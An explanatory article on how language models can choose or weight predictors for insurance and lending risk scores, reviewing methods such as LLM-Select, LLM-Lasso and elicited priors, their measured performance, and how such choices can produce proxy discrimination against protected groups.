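# Language models that choose predictors for risk scores, and proxy discrimination

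## Risk scores, rating factors and protected groups

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely or how costly a bad outcome, such as a car accident or a loan default, is for one person. Insurers turn risk scores into premiums, lenders use them to decide who may borrow and at what rate, and some public bodies use them to decide whose benefit claim or tax return to inspect. A formula computes each score from inputs called predictors, such as age or past claims. When insurers use predictors to set premiums, they call them "rating factors".

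Actuaries, who price insurance, have traditionally chosen predictors by combining their own judgement with tests on past data. A language model, a system such as GPT or Claude that is trained on large amounts of text and answers written requests, can now propose predictors in seconds without being given any of that data. Its proposal rests on a model prior, which is an assumption from its training about a predictor's importance or the direction or size of its effect. The prior may be sound, but it may also favour predictors that carry information about race, sex or another characteristic on which the law restricts decisions. A score built on those predictors can treat people differently by group even though group membership was never an input.

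### From past records to a price

Motor insurance is a convenient example because its pricing models are simple and some of its data are public. The insurer starts with historical records that show, for each policy, what it knew about the driver and the car, how long the cover ran and how many claims followed. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (Blier-Wong and Kusmenko, 2026) uses a French dataset of 676,782 policies and 35,976 claims, or about 10 claims per 100 years of cover. The nine candidate predictors are the driver's age; the car's age, brand, power and fuel; the region, the type of area and its population density; and the bonus-malus score, a running record of past claims that starts at 100 and can range from 50 to 230.

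The actuary then fits a model to these records. The usual one is a generalized linear model (GLM) with a log link, which for claim counts looks like this:

ln(expected claims) = ln(exposure) + β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Exposure is the length of cover in years, the x's are the predictors, and fitting means finding the β's that make the observed claims most probable. Terms that add on the log scale multiply on the ordinary scale, so each β becomes a multiplier, e^β. The finished tariff is then a base rate times a handful of factors, which a clerk could apply by hand.

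Take a 22-year-old with a clean record who lives in a dense city. All the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the reference customer makes 0.10 claims a year, the average claim costs €2,500, and the insurer adds 20 percent for expenses and profit. The base premium is 0.10 × 2,500 × 1.2 = €300. Suppose the fitted coefficients are 0.405 for drivers under 25, 0.182 for dense urban areas and −0.105 for a good bonus-malus score. The multipliers are then 1.50, 1.20 and 0.90, and the premium is

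€300 × 1.50 × 1.20 × 0.90 = €486.

If the insurer had left out the urban factor and changed nothing else, this customer would pay €405, which is €81 less. In practice, the actuary would refit the model without that factor, and the other multipliers would shift a little too.

In the example, every claim costs the same. Richman (2026) points out in *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* that turning a claim-frequency model into a real price also requires a model of claim costs, checks on calibration, and allowances for expenses, margins and competition. A lender's score has much the same structure, but it predicts default and is often used with a cut-off for approval.

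A GLM of this kind also assumes that the effect of each factor does not depend on the others. If very young drivers of powerful cars in cities are riskier than their three multipliers together imply, the actuary has to notice this and add a term for the combination. These added terms, along with the columns needed for categories like region and brand, turn nine fields into 48 columns in the standard GLM for the French data.

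The more records an insurer has, the more it can trust them. Actuaries weight the insurer's own experience by a credibility factor, Z = n/(n + k), where n is the volume of exposure and k is the ratio of random noise in claims to real differences between risks. Outside information gets the remaining weight, so the two count equally when n = k. A firm entering a new market has a small n, so it relies on industry tables, competitors' tariffs or expert opinion. A language model's prior is another such source, and insurers will presumably be most tempted to use it where they have the least data to check it against.

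### Choosing the predictors

Feature selection means deciding which of the available predictors a score will use. Its usual data-driven forms all consult the recorded outcomes.

The simplest selection method is a filter, which ranks each candidate predictor by how closely it tracks claims on its own and keeps the highest-ranked ones. Filters are quick, but they tend to keep near-duplicates and miss predictors that matter only in combination with others.

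Stepwise selection adds or drops one predictor at a time, refitting the model and keeping each change that gives a better trade-off between fit and complexity. The predictors it selects can depend on the order of the steps.

The lasso fits all the candidate predictors at once but adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. The penalty shrinks weak coefficients to exactly zero, which removes their predictors from the model.

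Methods based on decision trees select predictors while the model is being fitted, because each split uses whichever predictor best separates high claims from low ones. The analyst can then rank the predictors by how much they contributed.

Accuracy does not always determine which predictors a model should use. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko removed one predictor at a time from the French GLM and measured the error on 100,000 policies that the model had not seen, using Poisson deviance, a measure of misfit for counts on which lower is better. Removing the bonus-malus score raised the deviance from 0.3211 to 0.3276, about 2 percent, and they regard even 1 percent as potentially worth real money across a large portfolio. The deviance stayed at 0.3211 without population density or without area type, and was 0.3212 without region. These three geographic predictors overlap so much that dropping any one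 of them barely changes the error. In a case like this, accuracy hardly constrains the choice, so whoever draws up the list decides, whether by habit, by cost or on the advice of a language model, and the decision may matter much more to customers than its small effect on deviance suggests.

The law restricts decisions based on protected attributes, such as race or sex. Which attributes are protected depends on the place and the product. A proxy is a predictor that is not itself a protected attribute but carries information about one. For example, in a city where most Black residents live in a few districts, anyone who knows a person's postcode can guess that person's race better than chance. An insurer that has never recorded race but charges more in those districts will charge its Black customers more on average. The postcode may also carry legitimate information about accident risk, because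 traffic, junctions and street parking vary by area, so a single predictor can contain both kinds of information. Proxy discrimination occurs when people receive different scores because the proxy is, in effect, used to infer their protected attribute.

### Where a language model can enter

A language model can take part in building a score at six points, and only some of them involve choosing predictors.

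| Point of entry | What the model supplies | Does it choose predictors? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting data to collect | Questions for an application form, or datasets to buy | Yes, before any records exist |
| Selecting predictors | A shortlist or ranking of the available fields | Yes |
| Setting weights | A coefficient or multiplier for each field | Yes, because a weight of zero removes a field |
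| Writing modelling code | A program that prepares the data and fits the model | Only if the code creates, keeps or drops predictors |
| Turning text into predictors | Categories or numbers extracted from written material | Partly, depending on who defines the fields |
| Scoring people directly | A score or a decision | In effect yes, but with no list to inspect |

When a language model writes code, it is easy to misjudge whether it is also choosing predictors. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, built a team of AI agents that translates old actuarial programs into another programming language and checks the new outputs against the old. This leaves the predictors unchanged. In CAAFE, a method that Hollmann and colleagues published in 2023, the language model does choose predictors, because it reads a description of a dataset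 and writes Python code that adds new ones. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko note that CAAFE improved average performance across 14 datasets.

When a language model extracts predictors from text, the prompt affects whether people or the model choose them. In another of their case studies, Hatzesberger and Nonneman gave GPT-4o mini the written descriptions of 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims and asked for the main body part injured, the number of body parts injured and the cause. They sorted the answers into fixed categories and added them to a model that predicts the final cost of each claim. On claims held back for testing, the share of variation in (log) cost that the cost model explained rose from 22 to 48 percent. In a hand-checked sample of 100 claims, the language model had identified 91 percent of body parts and 83 percent of causes correctly. People had chosen the three fields,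 but if the prompt had asked for "anything relevant to cost", the language model would have chosen what to extract.

Embeddings are harder to classify. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a piece of text, arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. Blier-Wong and Kusmenko wrote a short description of each French policy, converted it with an embedding model, compressed the result by keeping the directions along which the descriptions differ most, and fitted an ordinary GLM to what remained. With 500 policies, the conventional GLM had a deviance of 1.208 and the best embedding version 0.359, but 500 policies contain fewer than 30 claims on average, so a GLM with 48 predictors is a weak baseline. With 500,000 policies, the conventional GLM had a deviance of 0.3211 and the embedding version 0.3120, while boosted decision trees reached 0.3145 using the ordinary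 predictors and no language model.

In that study, people picked the nine fields and the claims data determined the coefficients, but the embedding model may still skew the result. When Blier-Wong and Kusmenko grouped the policies by their embeddings, without using claims data, the groups mostly followed car brand, area and car age. Their claim frequencies ranged from 0.79 to 1.52 times the average, so the grouping did capture real differences in risk. The driver's age and the bonus-malus score, both important predictors in this dataset, differed little between the groups. A field that has little effect on the embedding could be lost in the compression, before the actuary fits any model.

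In the same study, Blier-Wong and Kusmenko added a line to each of 100,000 descriptions and priced them again with the model unchanged. "Race: White" raised the average predicted claim frequency by 14.6 percent and "Race: Black" by 12.8 percent. But "Favourite colour: blue" raised it by 16.1 percent, and a line giving the policyholder's height by 20.9 percent. The system reacted to any unfamiliar line, so the test is not evidence that it responds to race in particular. The test does indicate that a stray field can change a price more than ten extra bonus-malus points do, which is reason enough to control what goes into the description.

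### What insurers and lenders have disclosed

The best figures on insurers' use of generative AI, which includes language models, come from Europe. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. They write an estimated 80 percent of EU premiums, according to *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026), a note on the results by the consultancy iason. Nearly two-thirds already used the technology, though most were at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the uses they reported, 64 percent were internal, such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, drafting letters, and assisting programmers and underwriters. The other 36 percent were customer-facing, mainly chatbots and voicebots.

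Most of the concrete examples of language models in insurance come from claims handling and customer service. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is shaking up general insurance*, covers an app from the British insurer Aviva that runs on ChatGPT. Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, trained a model on past warranty claims to recommend repairs to the staff who approve them. In about 80 percent of the cases they evaluated, the recommendation was nearly identical to the repair on record. They deliberately did not use the model for financial predictions, and they say the use of language models in insurance is still limited.

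Insurers have used AI in pricing and underwriting for longer, but mostly not language models. In its 2024 report on digitalisation, EIOPA found that 50 percent of non-life insurers and 24 percent of life insurers used AI somewhere in the business, including pricing and underwriting, and that most of these systems were conventional machine learning trained on labelled records. *AI now mainstream at North American insurers* (Recamara, 2026) reports a Moody's finding that two-thirds of North American insurers and brokers have AI running in core operations, but that figure also covers AI of every kind.

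Even so, language models are moving closer to insurance pricing. In October 2026 the data company Verisk opened its underwriting data and ISO loss costs to Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Quick and Claude, according to Beinsure's *Verisk expands insurance AI integrations with Microsoft Copilot, Amazon Quick and Claude* (2026). Loss costs are industry-wide estimates of expected claims, and many US insurers start from them when they set rates. European insurers expect wider use of autonomous AI agents in underwriting within three to five years, according to *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the survey.

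Lenders have gone further in letting AI assess applicants, though it is often unclear what kind of AI they mean. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes banks that let AI tools score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules. Affirm now runs a transformer-based underwriting model at US checkouts. PYMNTS's *Affirm Rebuilds Underwriting to Approve Borrowers a Credit Score Can’t See* (2026) reports that this model approves some people whom the older models declined, including people with no credit score. A transformer is the type of neural network behind language models, but a lender can train one on payment records instead of text.

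EIOPA's summary and the accounts by DLA Piper and iason mention no insurer that lets a language model choose its rating factors, and no firm named above appears to have disclosed doing so. But insurers could be doing so without reporting it. An actuary who asks a coding assistant for a pricing model and keeps the variables it chose has let a language model choose predictors, yet in a survey the firm would report a coding assistant. Internal controls might not catch this either. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) describes exploratory research by MIT and the Society of Actuaries, which found that insurers' governance rules, written for models that return the same output every time, are under strain from generative AI.

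## How a language model picks or weights predictors

Elicitation means prompting a language model to choose, rank or weight predictors, and recording its output. The analyst writes a prompt that names the outcome and the candidate predictors, usually with a line describing each. The language model outputs a letter, a number or an ordered list, and a program converts this into a form that a statistical model can use.

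The methods differ most in how they use the language model's reply. Some drop the predictors it rejects before fitting the score. Others treat the reply as a starting assumption that the scorer's own records can override. For a firm with plenty of records, this difference probably matters more than the wording of the prompt.

### Choosing by name

The idea slightly predates ChatGPT. Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, put a yes-or-no question about each variable to the largest version of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). The prompt described the prediction task, gave a few worked examples with explanations, and ended with the name and a short description of one variable. GPT-3 then had to continue with Y or N. Instead of recording the letter, the researchers read off the probability that GPT-3 assigned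 to each one and computed

score = ln P(Y) − ln P(N).

If the model gives Y a probability of 80 percent and N 20 percent, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39. The analyst keeps every variable whose score exceeds a threshold, and can raise the threshold to get a shorter list.

The largest test used Californian census records to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 kept 59 of 281 fields. A logistic regression on those 59 was right 95 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent on all the fields, 95 percent after selection by the lasso, and 62 percent on random sets of 59. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, gained more, with its accuracy rising from 74 to 83 percent. But 95 percent is surprisingly high for predicting the length of a commute. Some of the census fields probably come close to stating the answer. If so, the test mainly measures whether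 a method finds those few fields.

Choi and colleagues also mixed the columns of unrelated datasets and checked whether GPT-3 could separate them. Mixing breast cancer data with census income data lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.4 to 85.1 percent, and filtering by GPT-3's scores brought it back to 89.4. GPT-3 kept a few census columns for the cancer task, including gender and age. That is medically sensible, but it also means that the filter responds only to relevance, and the law may restrict a relevant variable. Choi and colleagues warn that people must screen a model's answers about sensitive attributes.

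Many commercial models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers. Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, therefore worked only from the text of the replies, and compared three procedures:

- **LLM-Score** asks about one predictor at a time and gets back a number between 0 and 1. The analyst keeps the predictors with the highest numbers.
- **LLM-Rank** gives the model the whole list at once and gets it back in order of importance.
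- **LLM-Seq** builds the set in a conversation. The language model names a predictor, a program refits the statistical model with that predictor added, and the next prompt reports how well the new version performed in cross-validation (fitting on part of the records and testing on the rest, in rotation).

LLM-Seq therefore gets some feedback from the data, while LLM-Score and LLM-Rank get none. Jeong and colleagues tested all three on 14 datasets with roughly 10 to 70 features each, including two consumer credit datasets and the COMPAS records of criminal reoffending. They fitted a penalized regression to the predictors each procedure chose. With GPT-4, all three performed about as well as the lasso and other data-driven methods, although LLM-Score and LLM-Rank used only feature names and a description of the task.

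This is surprising, because two datasets with the same column names can contain different relationships. Names presumably work well because many relationships, such as the one between missed payments and default, are stable across datasets and people often write about them. Memory of particular datasets cannot fully explain the result, since four of the 14 appeared after the models' training data ended. GPT-4 also did well on seven much larger datasets with about 3,000 columns each. Smaller models were less reliable. Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters chose well on one of the new datasets but barely better than chance on another.

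Jeong and colleagues compared language models' scores with six statistical measures of importance. The scores did not consistently match any one measure, though agreement generally rose with model size. A score of 0.9 is therefore useful for ranking predictors, but it does not estimate a definite quantity that an actuary could check.

In *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection*, Li, Tan and Liu (2024) gave four models either written descriptions of the predictors or pairs of actual values. The models nearly always chose better with descriptions. On classification tasks, all four chose worse when the number of example records rose from 64 to 128. The study measured performance on these tasks by AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 reached an average of 0.783 with descriptions alone,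 while the best of three conventional methods reached 0.798 with the full data. The difficulty with raw values is probably dated, because a current coding agent would run a regression instead of reading numbers from the prompt, but the finding about descriptions is more likely to last.

### Turning the answer into a penalty

If a filter wrongly rejects a predictor, nothing later in the process brings it back. Zhang, Sagan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Lasso*, avoid this by letting the language model adjust the lasso instead of replacing it. The ordinary lasso charges every coefficient the same penalty per unit of size. In LLM-Lasso each predictor has its own penalty weight, which comes from the language model, and the fitted coefficients are those that minimize

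(1/2n)·||y − Xβ||² + λ·Σ w_j·|β_j|.

Here y holds the n recorded outcomes, X the predictors and β the coefficients. The first term measures how badly the model fits the records. In the second, λ sets the overall strength of the penalty and w_j is the language model's weight for predictor j. A low weight means that the language model rated the predictor as important. (Zhang and colleagues write the first term without dividing by n, which only changes the scale of λ.)

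An invented example shows how much the weights can change the estimates. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors are standardized (rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), the data alone give each an estimated effect of 0.20, and λ is 0.1. Because the predictors are uncorrelated, the minimization splits into a separate problem for each one. The solution moves each estimate towards zero by λ·w_j, stopping at zero.

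- With w = 0.5 the shift is 0.05, so the first predictor keeps 0.15.
- With w = 3 the shift would be 0.30, which is more than the whole estimate, so the second predictor drops to exactly zero.

The ordinary lasso, with both weights at 1, would have given each predictor a coefficient of 0.10. The data supported the two equally, so the language model's weights are the only reason one is in the score and the other is not. On the log scale of an insurance tariff, a coefficient of 0.15 is a surcharge of about 16 percent for each standard deviation of the predictor.

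The second predictor would stay in the model if λ were below 0.067. With more records, an analyst can usually use a smaller λ, which reduces the effect of a wrong weight.

In their most effective prompt, Zhang and colleagues asked the model for a penalty between 0.1 and 1 for each predictor, with a short reason, and told it that most penalties would be close to 1. Prompts that explained the mathematics behind the penalties worked less well. Their main application was classifying cancer types from the activity of 1,000 or more genes. They tested seven models, from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion, and also GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not disclosed. Larger models generally gave better results, though OpenAI's o1 did worse than GPT-4o. Supplying passages from a genetics database often helped too.

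The method raises each penalty to a power η, chosen by cross-validation, which controls how far it relies on the language model. If two predictors have penalties of 0.1 and 1, the second penalty is ten times the first at η = 1 and a hundred times the first at η = 2. At η = 0 the penalties are equal, which gives the ordinary lasso. Because η = 0 is always one of the options, Zhang and colleagues describe their method as guaranteed never to do worse than the ordinary lasso.

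A test of LLM-Lasso replaced 800 of 1,592 gene names with random strings. GPT-4o invented biological reasons for its ratings of the fake genes. Selecting genes by its scores alone gave noticeably worse results than choosing at random, but LLM-Lasso performed about as well as the ordinary lasso.

However, the guarantee applies only to the error measured in cross-validation, not to the error on new records. In *LLM Sparsity Prior for Robust Feature Selection*, Skinner, Guo and Li (2026) simulated data with 100 or 250 records and 1,000 candidate predictors, of which only 20 mattered, and varied the quality of the importance ratings from random to perfect. Good ratings greatly improved LLM-Lasso, but with mediocre ones, its error in estimating the coefficients was up to 1.64 times that of the ordinary lasso. Skinner and colleagues suggest that partly correct ratings can cause cross-validation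 to give the ratings too much weight.

In one simulation setting with 100 records and mediocre importance ratings, the ordinary lasso selected the relevant predictors about 90 percent of the time, but LLM-Lasso never selected a relevant predictor with the lowest rating. LLM-Lasso also selected irrelevant predictors with the highest rating 36 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary lasso. This should concern insurers, because a language model's ratings of predictors for a tariff are more likely to be mediocre than perfect or random.

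### Turning the answer into a probability of inclusion

Skinner and colleagues propose a more cautious way to use the same kind of rating. Their method starts from "spike-and-slab" regression, in which each predictor is either out of the model, with a coefficient of exactly zero, or in it, with a coefficient that the data determine. Before seeing any data, the analyst gives each predictor a probability of being in, and normally gives them all the same one. The LLM Sparsity Prior raises or lowers that probability according to a rating from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most important:

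θ_j = s · w_j^η / (average of w^η over all predictors).

θ_j is the prior probability that predictor j belongs in the model, s is the overall share of predictors expected to matter, and η again controls how much the ratings count. Suppose s is 0.10 and half the predictors have a rating of 5 and half a rating of 1. At η = 0 every predictor starts at 10 percent. At η = 1 the average rating is 3, so the highly rated predictors start at 16.7 percent and the others at 3.3 percent. At η = 2 the figures are 19.2 and 0.8 percent.

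The method treats η as unknown and puts half of the prior probability on η = 0, where the language model is ignored. The fit can fall back to that value if the ratings conflict with the records. In the simulations, results with random ratings were almost the same as with no ratings. In the 100-record setting, relevant predictors with the lowest rating still entered the model 20 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent without any ratings, a much smaller loss than with LLM-Lasso.

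Skinner and colleagues then applied the method to unpublished hospital records of heart-surgery patients, which the language model could not have seen in training. They predicted a rise in creatinine, a sign of kidney injury, in five groups of 163 to 265 patients with more than 1,000 predictors each. Ratings from 1 to 5 supplied by GPT-5.2 lowered the prediction error of spike-and-slab regression in all five groups, by 5 percent on average. When the researchers instead asked GPT-5.2 for the probabilities themselves, the error rose in every group, by about half for Black men.

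The choice of statistical method mattered more than the language model's ratings. Without ratings, a newer variant called the spike-and-slab lasso beat the older method with ratings in four of the five groups. Adding ratings to the newer variant improved it slightly in four groups and made it slightly worse in one.

The ratings can still change which predictors a model contains. Without them, the number of red blood cell transfusions during surgery had a 2.5 percent probability of belonging in the model. GPT-5.2 rated it 4, and the probability rose to 60 percent. Transfusions are a known risk factor for kidney injury, so this looks like a correction. But the ratings would also raise the probability of a predictor that the medical literature wrongly describes as important, unless the records clearly contradicted it.

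Some of the judgement in those ratings came from the prompt. It told GPT-5.2 to rate readings from the first 12 hours no higher than 3, and to give a 1 or 2 to variables that count how often staff ordered a test, because such counts reflect the staff's suspicions more than the patient's condition. An insurer could write similar rules about postcodes or occupations, so anyone reviewing a model's choices would need to see the prompt as well as the answers.

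### Asking for the coefficient itself

An analyst can also ask for the size of each effect. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, Zou and Liu (2026) describe the dataset and its features to a language model, tell it that it will not see the data, and ask for two numbers per coefficient. One is a best guess, and the other is a standard deviation expressing how uncertain that guess is. Together they define a Gaussian prior, a bell curve over the possible values of the coefficient. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the records. For a standardized predictor that is uncorrelated with the others, the result is a weighted average:

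posterior mean = (m/τ² + n·b/σ²) / (1/τ² + n/σ²),

where m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, b is the estimate from the data alone, n is the number of records and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the outcome.

Suppose the language model gives a predictor a mean of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the data show no effect (b = 0), and σ = 1. The prior then has the same weight as 1/0.10² = 100 records. After 80 records the coefficient is 100 × 0.30 / 180 = 0.167, so more than half of the language model's guess remains. After 10,000 records it is 100 × 0.30 / 10,100 = 0.003, which is negligible. The weight on the data follows the actuary's credibility formula, Z = n/(n + k), with k = 100.

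After 80 records, the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.075 and a 95 percent interval of about 0.02 to 0.31, which excludes zero. An analyst who looked only at the final output would conclude that the predictor matters, although the records contain no evidence that it does.

How long a mistaken guess lasts depends heavily on the uncertainty that the language model states. The table gives what remains of the 0.30 in the same example:

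| Stated standard deviation | After 80 records | After 1,000 records | After 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.250 | 0.086 | 0.012 |
| 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.071 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

Insurance data correct a prior more slowly than these figures suggest, because most policies have no claims in a given year. In a claim-frequency model with a log link, the information about a coefficient grows roughly with the number of claims, not the number of policies. A prior with a standard deviation of 0.10 therefore carries about as much information as 100 claims. The French motor data described earlier contain about 53 claims per 1,000 policies, so after 10,000 such policies, about 0.05 of the prior's 0.30 would remain. A predictor with no effect would then still add a surcharge of roughly 5 percent per standard deviation.

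Data can correct a language model's mistake about a predictor, even slowly, only if the firm collects that predictor. Jeong and colleagues suggest using language models to decide which features to collect, which is attractive where each medical test or survey question costs money. But if an insurer launching a new product leaves annual mileage off the application form because a model rated it as unimportant, the insurer will have no mileage data, and no later refit can reveal the mistake. Filtering out columns that the firm already has hides the same kind of mistake, unless someone tests the rejected columns. Wrongly excluding a predictor is therefore harder to correct than wrongly including one, whose influence will fade as records accumulate. One remedy would be to ask a random sample of applicants the rejected questions.

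Priors of this kind have another weakness when predictors are correlated. Zou and Liu found that language models tend to report the effect of each feature on its own, whereas a regression coefficient measures the effect with the other features held fixed. If two standardized predictors have a correlation of 0.6, and the first has a true effect of 0.30 while the second has none, the second will still show an association of 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 on its own. A language model that reports 0.30 and 0.18 describes both associations correctly, but a score that uses both as weights counts part of the same risk twice. It also raises people's scores for a predictor that has no effect of its own. Enough data will correct this, though slowly if the two predictors are very highly correlated. Zou and Liu tried rewording the prompt and adjusting the numbers afterwards, but neither fixed the problem.

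### Do the chosen predictors predict well?

Memar, Wang and Agah (2026), in *When Do LLMs Help with Feature Selection?*, compared language models with conventional selection methods on six datasets that they had held back from all training and tuning. The datasets cover income, student dropout, student grades, sonar signals, Parkinson's disease and house prices, and have 13 to 80 predictors each. The language models, Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.3 (70 billion), received the names of the predictors and summary statistics such as means and ranges, but no individual records. The researchers also trained two more versions of Qwen with reinforcement learning that rewarded selections that predicted well with few predictors.

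After each selection, the same kind of boosted-tree model made the predictions. The table shows averages over the three classification tasks (AUROC) and the three regression tasks (R², the share of variation explained). The two rows marked "limited" come from a separate test in which conventional methods could keep only about a third of the predictors and used only the training records.

| Selection method | Predictors kept | AUROC | R² |
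|---|---|---|---|
| None (all predictors) | 100% | 0.909 | 0.701 |
| Lasso | 67% | 0.910 | 0.620 |
| mRMR (relevant, non-overlapping predictors) | 49% | 0.889 | 0.692 |
| Boosted-tree importance | 49% | 0.897 | 0.689 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 61% | 0.878 | 0.682 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30% | 0.819 | 0.571 |
| Qwen2.5, with extra training (first version) | 33% | 0.799 | 0.596 |
| mRMR, limited | 33% | 0.872 | 0.663 |
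| Boosted-tree importance, limited | 33% | 0.890 | 0.646 |

The small model did clearly worse than the conventional methods. They stayed well ahead even with lists of about the same length, so its short lists are not the main reason. Extra training did not reliably help. Llama came much closer to the conventional methods. Its average on the regression tasks was higher than the lasso's, mostly because the lasso did badly on the Parkinson's data. There were only six datasets and five random splits of each, so small differences are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

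These results conflict less with those of Jeong and colleagues than they first appear to. In the earlier work, GPT-4 matched the lasso, but small models were erratic there too, and Qwen2.5-7B is a small model. Both models that Memar and colleagues tested date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

They also tested what the language model was responding to. Qwen2.5-7B chose predictors with the original column names, with anonymous labels, and with the original names shuffled so that each was on the wrong column. The summary statistics stayed with their true columns, and the number of predictors chosen was the same in all three conditions. On the regression tasks, the average R² was 0.556 with the original names, 0.359 with anonymous labels and about 0.40 with shuffled names. On the classification tasks, the differences in AUROC were under 0.02.

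The effect of misleading names was clearest in the house-price data, where shuffling the column names lowered R² from 0.886 to 0.542. Qwen selected many of the same labels with the original and shuffled names, but the two selections had no actual columns in common. It had followed the labels even though the statistics printed beside them described different variables. A mislabelled or badly named column in an insurer's database could mislead a model in the same way. The prompts in this experiment also hid the name of the outcome, so the test may understate how much names help in ordinary use.

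Zou and Liu provide the most careful evidence on elicited priors. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller and cheaper one, though neither developer has disclosed the number of parameters. They fitted regressions to samples of 20 or 50 records and compared each elicited prior with the best of several conventional priors centred on zero. Conventional priors of this kind assume no effect until the data show one, and most adjust their strength to the data.

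With 20 records, results on the four main benchmarks were mixed:

- On New York house sales from May and June 2026, too recent for either model to have memorized, Gemini's prior reduced the typical prediction error by 5.8 percent. The advantage was 2.2 percent with 50 records and had gone by 100.
- On partly simulated Californian housing data, Claude's prior reduced the error by 3.2 percent, but had no advantage with 35 records or more.
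- On data about the progression of diabetes, Claude's prior reduced the error by 0.8 percent.
- On real Californian housing data, Claude's prior made the error about 25 percent larger. A few extreme cases caused this, and on the remaining cases it did slightly better than the conventional priors.

Zou and Liu then used a fixed rule to pick further datasets, so that they could not favour convenient ones, and ended up with 18 outside problems. With 20 records, Gemini's priors clearly reduced the error on six problems, by 1.7 to 7.4 percent, and made little difference on eight. They increased the error on the other four by 8.8 to 57 percent, though two of those were synthetic datasets whose descriptions had nothing to do with how the data were generated.

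The gains were modest and limited to very small samples, while the losses were sometimes large. These results give an established motor insurer little reason to take the risk. The method is easier to justify for a new product or a rare type of loss, where a firm may have thousands of policies but only a few dozen claims.

The variable names mattered in this study too. When Zou and Liu replaced them with anonymous labels, Claude returned a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one for every coefficient, which amounts to making no guess. In a separate test, Gemini set priors for three problems based on known formulas from physics and economics that the prompt did not state. It got the sign of every relevant coefficient right and gave irrelevant variables a mean of exactly zero, but its estimates of the coefficients' sizes were some way off. This suggests that a language model is a better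 source for the direction of an effect than for its size, which determines the multiplier in a tariff.

Zou and Liu found that asking a model several times, or asking several models, and averaging the answers does not work as a safeguard. The errors of repeated answers from the same model had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, and switching between Claude and Gemini or rewording the prompt barely lowered them. Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. A firm that treats 20 agreeing answers as 20 independent opinions will be much too confident, and a second vendor's model adds much less reassurance than a second actuary might.

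The models' uncertainty estimates were also unreliable. Their 95 percent intervals contained the true coefficient anywhere from 10 to 100 percent of the time. The stated standard deviation controls how quickly data correct a mistake, so Zou and Liu recommend not taking it at face value. One alternative keeps the language model's best guess but uses the records to set how much weight it gets. On a test with deliberately random true coefficients, this cut the harm from wrong guesses, measured against a conventional prior of moderate width, by about three quarters. Another alternative blends the language model's prior with a neutral one, in proportion to how well each explains the records. This kept the error within 7.5 percent of the best available option in every outside test.

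Both corrections compare the language model's prior only with the available records, so they cannot detect a bias that the two share. Zou and Liu point out that elicited priors for housing, health and financial outcomes may reflect historical discrimination or contain proxies for protected attributes. If a lender's past decisions and the model's training text are biased in the same way, the records will appear to confirm the prior, and the resulting score may even predict well on past data.

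## How a neutral predictor comes to stand in for a protected group

A predictor can work as a proxy without anyone intending it to. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain why in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They define proxy discrimination as a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately harms members of a protected group, and that is useful to the firm at least partly because of that link with the group.

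Their main example is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a certain Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA variants, inherited gene variants that greatly raise the risk of some cancers. Members are more likely than other people to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why membership predicts claims. Membership is a proxy for genetic information, because it would probably no longer help predict claims if the insurer added genetic test results to the model.

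The surcharge would also fall mainly on Black customers, but Prince and Schwarcz do not count it as proxy discrimination by race. Adding race to the model would not change membership's predictive power if variables such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial differences in life expectancy. The same surcharge can therefore discriminate by proxy on one protected attribute and only incidentally burden people who share another.

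The classic cases of proxy discrimination were deliberate. When US laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, many refused to serve mainly Black districts instead, which became known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz argue that predictive systems can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. A fitting procedure gives weight to any column that tracks the outcome, whatever the reason. If genes affect claims and the law keeps genetic tests out of the data, columns that correlate with genes become more useful for predicting claims. Deleting the obvious ones, such as family history, shifts the weight to less obvious ones, such as viewing habits, spending or location.

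*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) argues that if the outcome itself is linked to a protected characteristic, any sufficiently accurate model will reproduce the link.

Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination virtually inevitable when the protected attribute has predictive power that no other available data capture more directly. Their argument applies better to systems that search thousands of columns than to a tariff with nine rating factors, which can contain only the proxies that someone put there.

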